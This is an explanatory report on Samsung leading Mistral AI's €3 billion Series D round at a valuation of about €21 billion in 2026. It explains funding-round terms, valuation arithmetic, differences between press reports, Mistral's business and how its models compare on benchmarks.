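# Samsung's reported talks to invest in Mistral at a €20 billion valuation (July 2026)

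## Mistral, Samsung and the terms of a funding round

On 22 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of phones and memory chips, was in talks to invest in Mistral, a French developer of artificial intelligence models, at a valuation of roughly €20 billion. Neither company confirmed the report. On 8 September Mistral announced a €3 billion funding round, led by Samsung, that valued it at more than €21 billion. Observers disagree about whether Mistral was worth that much, what Samsung wanted from the investment, and whether the deal makes Mistral more independent or less.

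### Mistral and what it sells

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. *Building With Mistral* (2023), by Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led Mistral's first funding round, describes them as key members of the AI research teams at Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. École Polytechnique, where Mensch and Lample studied, dates the founding to February in *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023), but Mensch dates it to May in a statement included in Orrick's *A Milestone in Generative AI Investment* (2024). The company was little more than three years old when its talks with Samsung were reported.

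Mistral's main product is the large language model, a program that writes text and computer code in response to a prompt. Each model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Mistral publishes the weights of some models, known as open-weight models, so that anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. It keeps others closed and charges customers to use them. Press coverage often loosely calls open-weight models "open source", though their licences can still be restrictive. Crowdfund Insider's *Paris based Mistral AI Announces €600M in Series B Funding* gives the example of Codestral, Mistral's programming model, whose 2024 licence ruled out commercial use of its output.

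Mistral's range has grown since then. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (2026) names Mistral Medium 3.5 as the flagship, but Samsung (2026) gives that title to Mistral Large in the announcement of its partnership with Mistral. Mistral also offers a chatbot, Le Chat, and specialised models such as Voxtral for audio and Mistral OCR for reading documents, and it trains custom models on clients' own data.

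Mistral's business differs from those of the big American laboratories in where the models run. Most customers run them "inside their own data centers and cloud environments", according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). On-premises use means running the models on the customer's own servers, so that data does not leave the customer's network. Mistral's phrase is broader, because cloud environments usually sit on rented machines. To run the models on-premises, the customer downloads a software package and installs it on a local cluster, typically with four or more Nvidia A100 or H100 processors, according to Sacra's analyst profile, *Mistral*.

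According to Sacra, companies that call a Mistral model over the internet pay by the token, a fragment of a word, while those that run models on their own premises pay an annual licence fee. Individuals can subscribe to Le Chat. Sacra also says the free open-weight models bring in developers, some of whom later move to a paid service.

More recently, Mistral has also begun to sell computing capacity. Customers can have Mistral host their models and choose whether the processing happens in Europe or the United States. They can also sign up for several years of access to data centres that Mistral builds. In August 2026, the company said it would host open models from other developers too, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

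Mistral has more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, according to the press release in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026). It pitches both companies and governments on sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation can keep using and controlling without another state's or company's permission. An open-weight model on the customer's own servers comes close to that, because nobody outside can switch it off. The customer still needs processors to run it and someone to train the next version.

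Young software companies usually describe their sales as annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription and contract income scaled up to a full year. A firm that took in €10 million from subscriptions last month has annual recurring revenue of €120 million, even if it has earned only €30 million since it opened. For a fast-growing company, the figure is well above the revenue already earned. Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, used this measure when he forecast $1 billion by the end of 2026, as Landauro and Howcroft report in the Reuters story *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

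### How a private funding round works

Mistral's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so they have no daily price. The price becomes known when the company sells new shares to investors in a funding round. The first round is usually called the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. Samsung led Mistral's fifth round, the Series D.

A funding round begins with talks, in which the company tells possible investors how much it wants to raise and at roughly what price. Many of the figures that reach newspapers date from this stage, before either side has committed to anything. If an investor is serious, the two sides write a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price, the amount and the main rights that come with the new shares. Most of a term sheet is not legally binding. Lawyers then review the company's books and contracts and draft the full agreements.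 At signing, the investors commit to pay, often on conditions such as government clearance. At closing, once those conditions are met, the investors pay and the company issues the shares. Signing and closing can fall on the same day or months apart.

Reported figures for a funding round can change before the company confirms them, and Mistral's have both fallen and risen. In December 2023, the company was rumoured to be close to raising €450 million. A week later it confirmed €385 million, about 14% less, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral AI confirms €385M Series A funding round* (2023). Its next round valued the company at $6 billion, compared with around $5 billion in reports from the month before, according to SiliconANGLE's *French open-source AI model startup Mistral AI raises $640M at $6B valuation* (2024).

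One investor normally leads the round, negotiating the price and terms and often investing the most money. The others mostly accept what the lead has agreed. Two or more investors can be co-leads, though you can't tell much from the title about how they divide the work or the money.

Investors also differ in their aims. A financial investor, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wants to sell its shares for more than it paid. A strategic investor buys a stake partly for business reasons, such as gaining a customer, a supplier or access to technology. It may accept a price that a purely financial investor would refuse because it expects to gain elsewhere, so a high price from a strategic lead investor is weaker evidence of what the shares alone are worth. Critics use the term "circular financing" when a supplier funds a customer that spends some of the money on the supplier's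 products. Mistral already has a similar relationship with Nvidia, which owns shares in the company and whose systems Mistral uses in its data centre at Les Ulis, near Paris.

The word "valuation" has two meanings, and the difference can be large. Take an invented company that its owners and a group of investors agree is worth €80 million as it stands. That is the pre-money valuation. The investors put in €20 million in exchange for new shares. The company now has everything it had before plus €20 million in the bank, so its post-money valuation is €100 million, and the investors own

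€20 million ÷ €100 million = 20%.

The earlier owners' share falls from 100% to 80%, which investors call dilution. If the €100 million had been the pre-money figure instead, the same €20 million would bring the post-money valuation to €120 million and buy only 16.7%. When a news story mentions only "a valuation of €100 million", readers can't tell which figure it means.

A post-money valuation is also an extrapolation from the price of part of the company. In the example, the investors paid €20 million for a fifth of the company, which implies €100 million for the whole, although nobody offered that much for it. New investors also usually get rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being repaid first if the company is sold for a low price, so the price they pay tends to overstate what everyone else's shares are worth.

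### Mistral's rounds from 2023 to 2025

Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists the amounts and dates of all the company's funding rounds. The early valuations come from other sources. The Decoder, a German technology news site, reported that the four-week-old company was valued at €240 million in June 2023, but did not say whether that included the new money. *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023), published by Latham & Watkins, the lead investor's law firm, gives the Series A valuation as €2 billion.

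| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2023 | €105m | €240m | Lightspeed |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385m | €2bn post-money | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Series B | June 2024 | €600m | €5.8bn post-money | General Catalyst, DST Global |
| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7bn | €11.7bn post-money | ASML |

That adds up to about €2.8 billion, though not all of it bought shares. Crowdfund Insider, citing the Financial Times, splits the Series B into €468 million of equity and €132 million of debt. Lenders are repaid with interest and get no shares unless the loan converts. On those figures, the new shareholders of 2024 received about 8% of Mistral, rather than the 10% they would have received if the full €600 million had bought shares. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI's €595 Million Series* (2024) puts the Series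 B total at €595 million and names DST Global as a lead investor alongside General Catalyst, while SiliconANGLE names only General Catalyst.

*Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), a notice from Caisse des Dépôts, the French state's investment institution, gives the terms of the Series C. Mistral's valuation rose steeply, by about 72% in fifteen months, from €5.8 billion in June 2024 to a pre-money €10 billion in September 2025. Adding the €1.7 billion in cash that investors put in brings the later figure to €11.7 billion, which makes the valuation appear to have doubled.

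ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion, and Sacra describes it as Mistral's largest shareholder after the round. Calculated as in the invented example, its stake is €1.3 billion divided by €11.7 billion, or 11.1%. ASML (2025) gave the stake as approximately 11% "on a fully diluted basis", which counts shares that employees and others have the right to acquire later. As a strategic investor, ASML also signed a long-term collaboration agreement with Mistral, and its chief financial officer took a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, where ASML has an advisory role.

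In February 2024, Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership that gave Mistral access to computing power on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft led none of Mistral's funding rounds, but TechRadar's *ASML invests $1.5 billion in OpenAI's European rival Mistral AI* counted it among the existing investors by the time of the Series C.

### Samsung Electronics and its venture arm

Samsung Electronics had 308 subsidiaries at the end of 2025. Its *2025 Business Report* describes two main divisions. Device eXperience sells phones, televisions and household appliances. Device Solutions, which makes chips, signed up to use Mistral's models in September 2026.

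Device Solutions has three businesses. Memory makes DRAM, the fast working memory of a computer, and NAND flash, which keeps its contents when the power goes off. System LSI designs phone processors and camera sensors. Foundry makes chips to order for other companies. Processors are logic chips, which carry out calculations, and few companies make both memory and logic chips at scale.

Discussions of the deal often mention high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips packaged next to an AI processor to feed it data quickly. Language models rely heavily on HBM because producing each new token requires reading a large part of the model's weights from memory, and an expensive processor sits idle if that memory is slow.

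Samsung Venture Investment Corporation (SVIC) is a separate company from Samsung Electronics. *Samsung Venture Investment Corporation*, a profile by the American medical technology consortium MTEC, calls it the venture investment arm of the Samsung Group, the family of 67 Korean companies that includes Samsung Electronics. SVIC sets up funds that buy stakes in young companies, and much of the money comes from Samsung Electronics. Samsung's *Transaction with SVIC* (2015) records a contribution of 198 billion won to a 200 billion won fund (99%). Samsung's *Transaction with Affiliate Company* (2021), which covers another 99 billion won, gives the purpose as "technical and business cooperation" through stakes in startups. At the end of 2025, Samsung Electronics had 17 such funds among its subsidiaries and owned more than half of each.

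Samsung's venture arm invested in Mistral two years before the Financial Times story. The deal database MergerLinks (2024) lists it among the Series B investors, alongside Nvidia, Cisco, IBM and another Korean firm, Hanwha Asset Management. SiliconANGLE's report from the day of the announcement also names it. Landauro and Howcroft write that Samsung Electronics first invested in Mistral in September 2026, which is consistent with these sources because the venture arm is a separate legal entity. Samsung Electronics probably supplied most of the money in 2024 too, given how the venture arm raises its funds, but this is an inference because the investor lists don't include amounts.

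The stake was probably small, since MergerLinks names 21 investors in a round that sold about 8% of the company. The September 2026 press release does not list the venture arm as a participant, which suggests that it bought no more shares then. It may well have kept the shares it had, though the new round would have diluted them.

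## What was reported in July 2026 and what was signed in September

### June: Mistral seeks €3 billion

Bloomberg first reported the funding round on 12 June 2026, almost six weeks before the Financial Times linked Samsung to it. Telecomlive's *France’s Mistral in funding talks at about €20 billion valuation* appears to reproduce the opening of Bloomberg's story. Unnamed people familiar with the private talks told Bloomberg that Mistral wanted to raise around €3 billion at a valuation of roughly €20 billion. They said the talks were at an early stage and the terms could change, and that the valuation might go higher if enough investors wanted to take part.

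That last remark calls for some caution because anyone close to a share sale may have an interest in the price. Talk of strong demand helps the seller, and readers can't tell which side Bloomberg's sources were on.

Mistral declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*. Bloomberg did not name any possible investors. SiliconANGLE called ASML a plausible candidate in *Mistral reportedly seeking $3.5B funding round amid physics AI push* (2026) because existing shareholders often join later rounds. ASML did take part in September. The new money would bring Mistral's total funding since 2023, including loans, to €6.5 billion, according to Sifted's *Mistral in talks to raise at €20bn valuation, reports say* (2026).

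### Microsoft's agreement of 21 July

On 21 July, the day before the Financial Times story, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a large expansion of the partnership they began in 2024. The most expensive part is computing capacity. Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's latest AI processors, called Vera Rubin, and Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity for its own cloud and AI services. In another version of the press release, the companies call this "a multibillion dollar commitment from Microsoft". They did not give the exact value or the amount of computing power, according to AFP's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026).

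The rest of the agreement is about distribution. Microsoft added Mistral Medium 3.5 and the document reader OCR 4 to Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and added Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio, where companies build their own assistants. Customers can also run Mistral's models on Azure Local, which puts Microsoft's cloud software on the customer's own hardware and can work without an outside connection. The two companies plan to look for large customers together and will pay for trial projects to win them over.

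Microsoft is acting as a customer in this agreement, which commits it to spending billions of dollars to rent processors from Mistral. It receives computing capacity rather than the new shares an investor would get in a funding round, so the agreement doesn't change who owns Mistral. Mistral can count the payments as revenue as it delivers the capacity, which it could not do with money from selling shares.

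Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, confirmed this in a joint interview with Mensch for Reuters. Smith said the deal included no new financial stake in Mistral, Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Mensch declined to give specifics of the agreement or to comment on Bloomberg's report about the funding round.

A contract like this can still help a company raise money. It gives Mistral a steady income to borrow against, as 张 pointed out in *三星洽谈投资法国AI独角兽Mistral，公司估值将升至200亿欧元* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Mistral had borrowed $830 million earlier in the year to build data centres. The Microsoft deal may also have made the shares more attractive, but Bloomberg had reported the €20 billion valuation more than five weeks before the companies announced the deal. Investors who knew of the negotiations could have priced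 the contract in, but nobody outside the talks can say whether they did.

### The Financial Times report of 22 July

The following day, the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Samsung was in talks to join the round. Reuters repeated the main claims in *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation* but said it could not immediately verify them. Many other outlets retold the story without sources of their own, so the number of headlines doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

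A source with direct knowledge told Sifted, the European startup news site, that Samsung was in talks to back the round (Leprince-Ringuet, 2026, *Samsung in talks to back Mistral’s Series D, say reports*). This person was also anonymous and could have been one of the people who spoke to the Financial Times. Still, a second newsroom had checked that the talks existed, though it did not separately confirm how much Samsung might pay.

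Accounts of that amount differ. *Samsung reportedly in talks to back Mistral at €20bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Financial Times reported "hundreds of millions of euros" and other outlets then rounded this up to about €1 billion. But Reuters attributed both figures to the Financial Times, reporting that Samsung was in talks to invest hundreds of millions and could invest about €1 billion. 张 and Leprince-Ringuet both wrote "up to" €1 billion, as did *FT* (2026), from the Austrian news agency APA, and The Decoder's *Samsung deepens its AI empire with a potential billion-euro stake*. The Financial Times probably gave hundreds of millions as the general scale and €1 billion as the upper end, since so many outlets are unlikely to have made the same rounding error.

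If so, "about €1 billion" was already a little too strong, and some retellings went further. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Samsung’s Mistral Talks Could Give Europe’s AI Push a Powerful Chip Backer* described Samsung as being in "advanced talks" to invest that amount. Other accounts don't support "advanced". 张 wrote that the negotiations were continuing and the terms were not final, and Stanciuc noted that the Financial Times itself had described both the amount and the valuation as subject to change. None of the July accounts mentions a signed term sheet.

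The Financial Times also reported that the Swedish investment firm EQT was in talks to back the round through the Scaleup Europe Fund, an EU-backed fund that it manages. Sifted had already reported that EQT might lead or co-lead the round, which was more specific than the version Reuters relayed.

The size of the whole round is less clear. Leprince-Ringuet and Stanciuc gave the €3 billion figure that Bloomberg had reported in June, but 张 wrote that the total would probably exceed €5 billion. The higher figure may include loans, or someone may have confused the round with the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has about €5 billion to invest, but these are guesses.

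Reuters noted that Samsung had said in April it would consider investments and acquisitions where necessary, but that statement was about robotics. That same month, Korean media reported talks between Samsung and Mistral about memory chips, which are a more relevant precedent.

Neither Samsung nor Mistral confirmed or denied the report, and outlets gave different accounts of their responses. In an earlier version of the Reuters story, Parashuraman wrote that neither company had immediately responded. By the later version, Mistral had declined to comment and Samsung had still not responded. Leprince-Ringuet got the same result from both companies. APA could not reach either company, while 张 wrote that Samsung, Mistral and EQT had all declined to comment. Stanciuc wrote that Samsung and Mistral had both declined to comment to Reuters, which matches neither version of the Reuters story.

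Most of these differences probably come from timing, since a company that misses a reporter's first deadline can decline to comment an hour later. Mistral's refusal to comment is very weak evidence for the talks. The company received the question and chose not to deny the story, but many companies refuse to comment on any report about a possible deal, true or false.

### "Einstieg" and "another investment" in the German-language coverage

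APA wrote that Samsung was considering an "Einstieg" (literally "stepping in") at Mistral. German-language business reporters use the word when an investor buys into a company, and it usually implies that the investor had no shares before. APA also used it for ASML's investment in 2025, when ASML was new to Mistral. It fits Samsung less well, because the group's venture arm had been a shareholder since 2024.

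APA's headline was also softer than the original, as it had Samsung considering an investment ("erwägt"), whereas the Financial Times reported that Samsung was in talks. The Austrian magazine trend ran the APA story with a photo caption that put Mistral's possible valuation at around €12 billion, roughly the September 2025 figure, although the article below it had the new figure of €20 billion.

On the German computer hardware site Hardwareluxx, Gerke (2026), in *Nach Microsoft könnte Samsung folgen*, connected the two pieces of news from that week. Microsoft had agreed to buy computing capacity, and Samsung was discussing buying part of Mistral. The full headline, roughly "Samsung could follow Microsoft: another investment in the billions in prospect for Mistral" in English, is defensible because the German word "Investition" can mean spending on equipment as well as buying shares. But "follow"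 and "another" suggest that Samsung was about to make the same kind of deal as Microsoft.

English-language headlines blurred the same distinction. Reuters wrote in its headline that Microsoft would "fund" Mistral's expansion, although Dastin made clear in the article that Microsoft was taking no new stake. APA more carefully called the agreement a "Kooperation" (cooperation) worth billions.

Microsoft owns a stake in Mistral from a much smaller deal. In February 2024, Microsoft said it was investing in the company, then valued at €2 billion, but gave no financial details, according to Newsio (2024). The Verge put the investment at €15 million, or about $16 million, which would buy at most 0.75% of Mistral at that valuation. If the July 2026 agreement is in fact "multibillion", it is worth at least $2 billion, more than a hundred times as much.

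Microsoft supplied Mistral with computing capacity under their 2024 partnership, but two years later Mistral had its own processors to rent to Microsoft. Mistral's finance chief, Bergqvist, confirmed to Reuters in September that Microsoft had not bought shares in the Series D, as Landauro and Howcroft report.

### The announcements and the signing at the Élysée

Mistral announced the round on the morning of Tuesday 8 September. 권 (2026) reported the news in *삼성, ‘유럽의 오픈AI’에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도* at 15:27 Korean time (08:27 in Paris).

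Samsung and Mistral signed an investment agreement at the Élysée Palace in Paris later that day, after South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, and Emmanuel Macron had finished their summit talks, according to *Samsung Electronics-Mistral AI Investment Agreement Signed on Occasion of Lee-Macron Summit* (Choi, 2026). Samsung would become a strategic investor, and Mistral would help develop a secure AI model for Samsung's exclusive use. Lee's office said it expected the agreement to speed up high-tech cooperation between the two countries as well as between the two companies.

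Photographs in *Samsung Leads 4.7 Trillion Won Investment in French AI Firm Mistral* (Han, 2026) show Mensch and Lee Jong-myung, a Samsung executive vice president, with both presidents and Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee. The captions describe the companies as "exchanging" an investment agreement, whereas Choi reports that they signed it. The two companies had clearly settled the main terms beforehand, since Mistral had published them that morning. The contract may have become binding at the ceremony, or the lawyers may have completed the paperwork earlier. Choi calls the event a signing ceremony for memorandums of understanding, which are usually non-binding, but describes the Samsung document as an investment agreement.

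Samsung announced the investment on the evening of Tuesday 8 September in Paris, when it was already 9 September in Seoul. Sources give both dates because the Business Wire press release is dated 8 September and the version on Samsung's Korean website 9 September. The announcement also covers the technical partnership with Samsung's chip division, and describes the shares as "a strategic equity stake to support long-term technology collaboration". It does not give a closing date for the share purchase.

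### The terms of the Series D

Mistral raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion, and its law firm, Orrick, gives the same terms. Subtracting the new money leaves a pre-money valuation of more than €18 billion. Mistral called the deal the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Landauro and Howcroft made that claim only for privately owned companies.

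Samsung Electronics led the round. The press release in StorageNewsletter lists two co-leads, the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity, an American investment firm that already held shares. Landauro and Howcroft describe the round as jointly led by all three. The announcement gives only the total, not how much each investor paid, so it doesn't settle which description is more accurate.

Three other investors were new to Mistral: the private equity firm Advent, funds and accounts managed by BlackRock, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Seventeen existing investors also took part, including ASML, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, DST Global, Salesforce Ventures, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the bank BNP Paribas. Every firm that had led or co-led an earlier Mistral round invested again.

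The return of existing shareholders is a modestly good sign for Mistral. They usually know more about a company than newcomers do, and they can keep their old shares without buying more. But they also have a reason to support a higher price, which raises the value of the shares they already own. Han calls their reinvestments significant but doesn't give the amounts, which would be more informative than the investors' names.

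Mistral said it would spend the money on research, computing capacity for training models, infrastructure and expansion abroad. The company may go public later, but Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that the timing was "still up in the air" and that Mistral was not discussing it.

### How the reports compare with the outcome

| | Reported in June and July | Announced in September |
|---|---|---|
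| Valuation | Roughly €20bn | More than €21bn post-money |
| Size of round | About €3bn; more than €5bn in one account | €3bn |
| Samsung's role | Possible investor | Lead investor |
| Samsung's cheque | Hundreds of millions of euros, possibly about €1bn | Not disclosed |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | In talks to invest, possibly as lead or co-lead | Co-lead |
| Other investors | Not named | PSG Equity as co-lead, and 20 others |
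| Microsoft | Buying computing capacity, with no new stake | Did not take part |

Bloomberg had the size of the round right in June, and the Financial Times correctly identified two of the three investors who would head it. The main thing the reports missed was Samsung's eventual role as lead investor. The figure of more than €5 billion was wrong for the Series D, unless it included money that Mistral meant to raise separately.

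The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* describes the September valuation as higher than the €20 billion reported in July. That is correct if the €20 billion was a post-money valuation, which makes the increase about 5% or slightly more. If it was a pre-money valuation, adding €3 billion would have given €23 billion, and Mistral settled for less than it had hoped.

The first reading is more likely, because 张 wrote that €20 billion would be the valuation once the round was complete, which makes it post-money. Bloomberg also compared it with the previous September's €11.7 billion, which was also post-money. The increase looks larger in dollars, from $22.8 billion in the July Reuters story to about $24.4 billion at the September exchange rate, partly because the euro had strengthened.

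MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026) noted the day after the round that Samsung had not disclosed the exact amount it had invested. Two Korean reports, by 권 and by 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대*, add that the size of its stake is also undisclosed. A year earlier, ASML had published both figures for its own investment.

Some headlines made it easy to mistake the total raised for Samsung's own investment. The 4.7 trillion won in the title of Han's article is the whole €3 billion round, and the article wrongly describes Samsung's investment as the largest in the history of European technology companies. The round as a whole, which had 23 named investors, set that record. 권 warned readers about this confusion.

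The available figures set only loose limits on how much Samsung invested. If it invested the most, as lead investors often do, it put in more than the average of €130 million per investor, unless all 23 paid the same. If it invested €1 billion, the top of the range reported in July, it supplied a third of the round. It could have invested even more, since the terms were still open in July and Samsung took on a bigger role than the reports had described.

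Samsung's *2026 3Q Interim Business Report* (2026) covers the quarter in which the companies signed the deal, so it is the natural place to look for more detail. *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 시설투자 57조…93% 반도체에 집행* (이, 2026), an article mainly about capital spending, says Samsung filed the report on 16 November. Samsung spent 57 trillion won on facilities in the first nine months of the year, 93% of it on semiconductors. That total excludes purchases of shares in other companies, so it can't be used to work out the size of the Mistral investment. For scale, an investment of €1 billion, or nearly 1.6 trillion won, would equal less than 3% of that spending.

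The Financial Times mentioned the venture arm's earlier investment in its July story, as 张 recounts. This is consistent with Landauro and Howcroft's September report of a first investment, because that report was about Samsung Electronics itself. Many of the July stories referred only to "Samsung", without specifying whether the electronics company or the venture arm would invest.

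## Was Mistral worth €20 billion?

### What the price implies

Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2026) rounds the post-money valuation to €21 billion, so the investors who put in the €3 billion together bought

€3 billion ÷ €21 billion = 14.3%.

That is the most Samsung could own from this round, even if it had supplied all the money. An investment of €1 billion would have bought about 4.8% of Mistral, and €300 million, a low reading of "hundreds of millions", would have bought about 1.4%. ASML's 11.1% stake from the previous year falls to about 9.5%, before counting any shares it bought in September. Samsung would have had to spend about €2 billion to match ASML's 9.5%.

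July's figure of roughly €20 billion was probably post-money, but the stakes come out much the same either way:

| | Pre-money | Post-money | €3bn buys | €1bn buys | €300m buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, if €20bn was pre-money | €20bn | €23bn | 13.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| July, if €20bn was post-money | €17bn | €20bn | 15.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| September | €18bn | €21bn | 14.3% | 4.8% | 1.4% |

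The choice matters more for the price of the existing business, which was €20 billion on the first reading and €17 billion on the second.

The Next Web and The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026) both described the valuation as having nearly doubled in a year. The post-money valuation rose 79%, from €11.7 billion to €21 billion, but €3 billion of that increase is cash from the new investors. Existing shares gained about 54%, from €11.7 billion to the pre-money valuation of €18 billion. ASML's original €1.3 billion of shares would now be worth about €2 billion on paper.

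Even 54% may be slightly too high, because it assumes that Mistral issued no other shares between the two rounds. Companies often issue shares to employees and sometimes to pay for acquisitions. Mistral acquired at least one company, the software deployment company Koyeb, according to Asplund's analyst note for Sacra, *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*.

### The buyers' case

In a press release carried by StorageNewsletter, Mistral argues that the main question in the early years of generative AI was who could build the most powerful model, but that customers now also want AI that doesn't require "surrendering control over the infrastructure". Mistral says it is the only company that offers open-weight models, the computing capacity to run them and finished products together.

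In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries, who worry about losing access to closed models. A bank with that worry might reasonably choose a weaker model that runs on its own servers over a stronger one that a supplier or a government could withdraw.

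The buyers can also point to fast growth. Asplund estimates that Mistral's annual recurring revenue reached $400 million in January 2026, about twenty times as much as a year earlier. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that the customer base was growing particularly in Asia and North America, and forecast $1 billion by the end of the year. The French Tech Journal reports that Mensch said on CNBC he expected "to be beating" that figure if current trends continued.

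If the whole $1 billion came from 125 large customers, they would pay an average of $8 million a year each. That's a lot for a software contract, but possible for companies the size of Airbus or HSBC. The real average is probably lower, since Mistral has more than 125 such customers and also earns money from developers and Le Chat subscribers.

Microsoft's agreement to rent processors from Mistral adds steady income, but it isn't clear how much of that income, if any, is in the $1 billion forecast. If it makes up a large part, the rest of the business is growing more slowly than the forecast suggests.

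Mensch told Bloomberg that Mistral was probably still undervalued, according to AInauten's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion With Samsung Leading the Round*, but chief executives usually say this about their companies. The involvement of PSG Equity, Advent and BlackRock is better evidence for the valuation, because they are financial investors with no chips to sell to Mistral.

### Data centres and debt

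Mistral will put some of the money into its own data centres, and plans to build far more than it has now. It trained its latest large model, Mistral Large 4, on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, which Stock described to Nolan as "a fraction of what all the competitors use". *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the training took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors.

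Mistral's data-centre plans have grown quickly. When it borrowed $830 million for data centres earlier in 2026, European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* reported that it was aiming for 200 megawatts in Europe. In August, Mistral announced plans for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, five times the earlier figure and a hundred times the size of the cluster that trained Large 4.

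The gigawatt is an upper limit. Mistral sells customers multi-year access to its capacity as "European Compute Units" and says their combined commitments will help determine how much it builds and where. The chief executives of ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM and the travel technology company Amadeus endorsed the plan, but Mistral did not say how much any of them had committed.

Lenders get their money back before shareholders do, and a data centre costs a great deal before it earns anything. Both facts affect what the shares are worth. Mistral will probably need to borrow more or sell more shares well before 2030, so later rounds are likely to dilute the stakes of the September 2026 investors.

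### How Mistral's models compare

Mistral's models are well behind the best. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, combines the results of nine tests into an Intelligence Index that covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the current version, introduced in October, 60% of the index is based on tests whose questions or answers are private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

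Mistral Large 4 scored 26 in Artificial Analysis' late-November results for Mistral's models. The leading American models scored around 60, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
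| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 26 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 5 |

The lower Chinese scores and the Claude Haiku 5.5 score date from October, and the index has had minor revisions since, so differences of a point or two mean little. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview of Large 4 scored 38 in early October, but on the older, easier index.

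The comparison with Chinese models is more damaging to Mistral than the one with American models. Customers who want to run a model on their own servers can download GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which both score higher than Large 4, but not Claude or GPT-6.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro became another option after October. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked it the best model with downloadable weights in early December.

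So to justify its price, Mistral needs customers who want control and also refuse to use a Chinese model. Stock gave Nolan two reasons they might refuse: China could restrict exports of its models, and someone could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets. Some banks, defence companies and governments will surely find these reasons persuasive. But Mistral weakened the argument in August when it began selling access to a Chinese model itself.

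Large 4 does better at programming. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding and reports that it scored 48% on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, about the same as GLM-5.3, while using 47% fewer tokens per task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Large 4 scored 41% and GLM-5.3 scored 40%. Nolan notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the same test. In blind comparisons by the data company Surge, graders preferred Large 4's code to that of all three Chinese models tested, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 78% of the time.

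Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own results don't quite support this. In those results, Large 4 scores 51% on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. Maier (2026) notes in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Mistral reports the highest score of any model on one of the cybersecurity tests, but that several leading closed models score near zero on it because they refuse the task. Maier describes Large 4 as "a real jump for Mistral" and the strongest open-weight model from outside China, but "mid-pack" overall.

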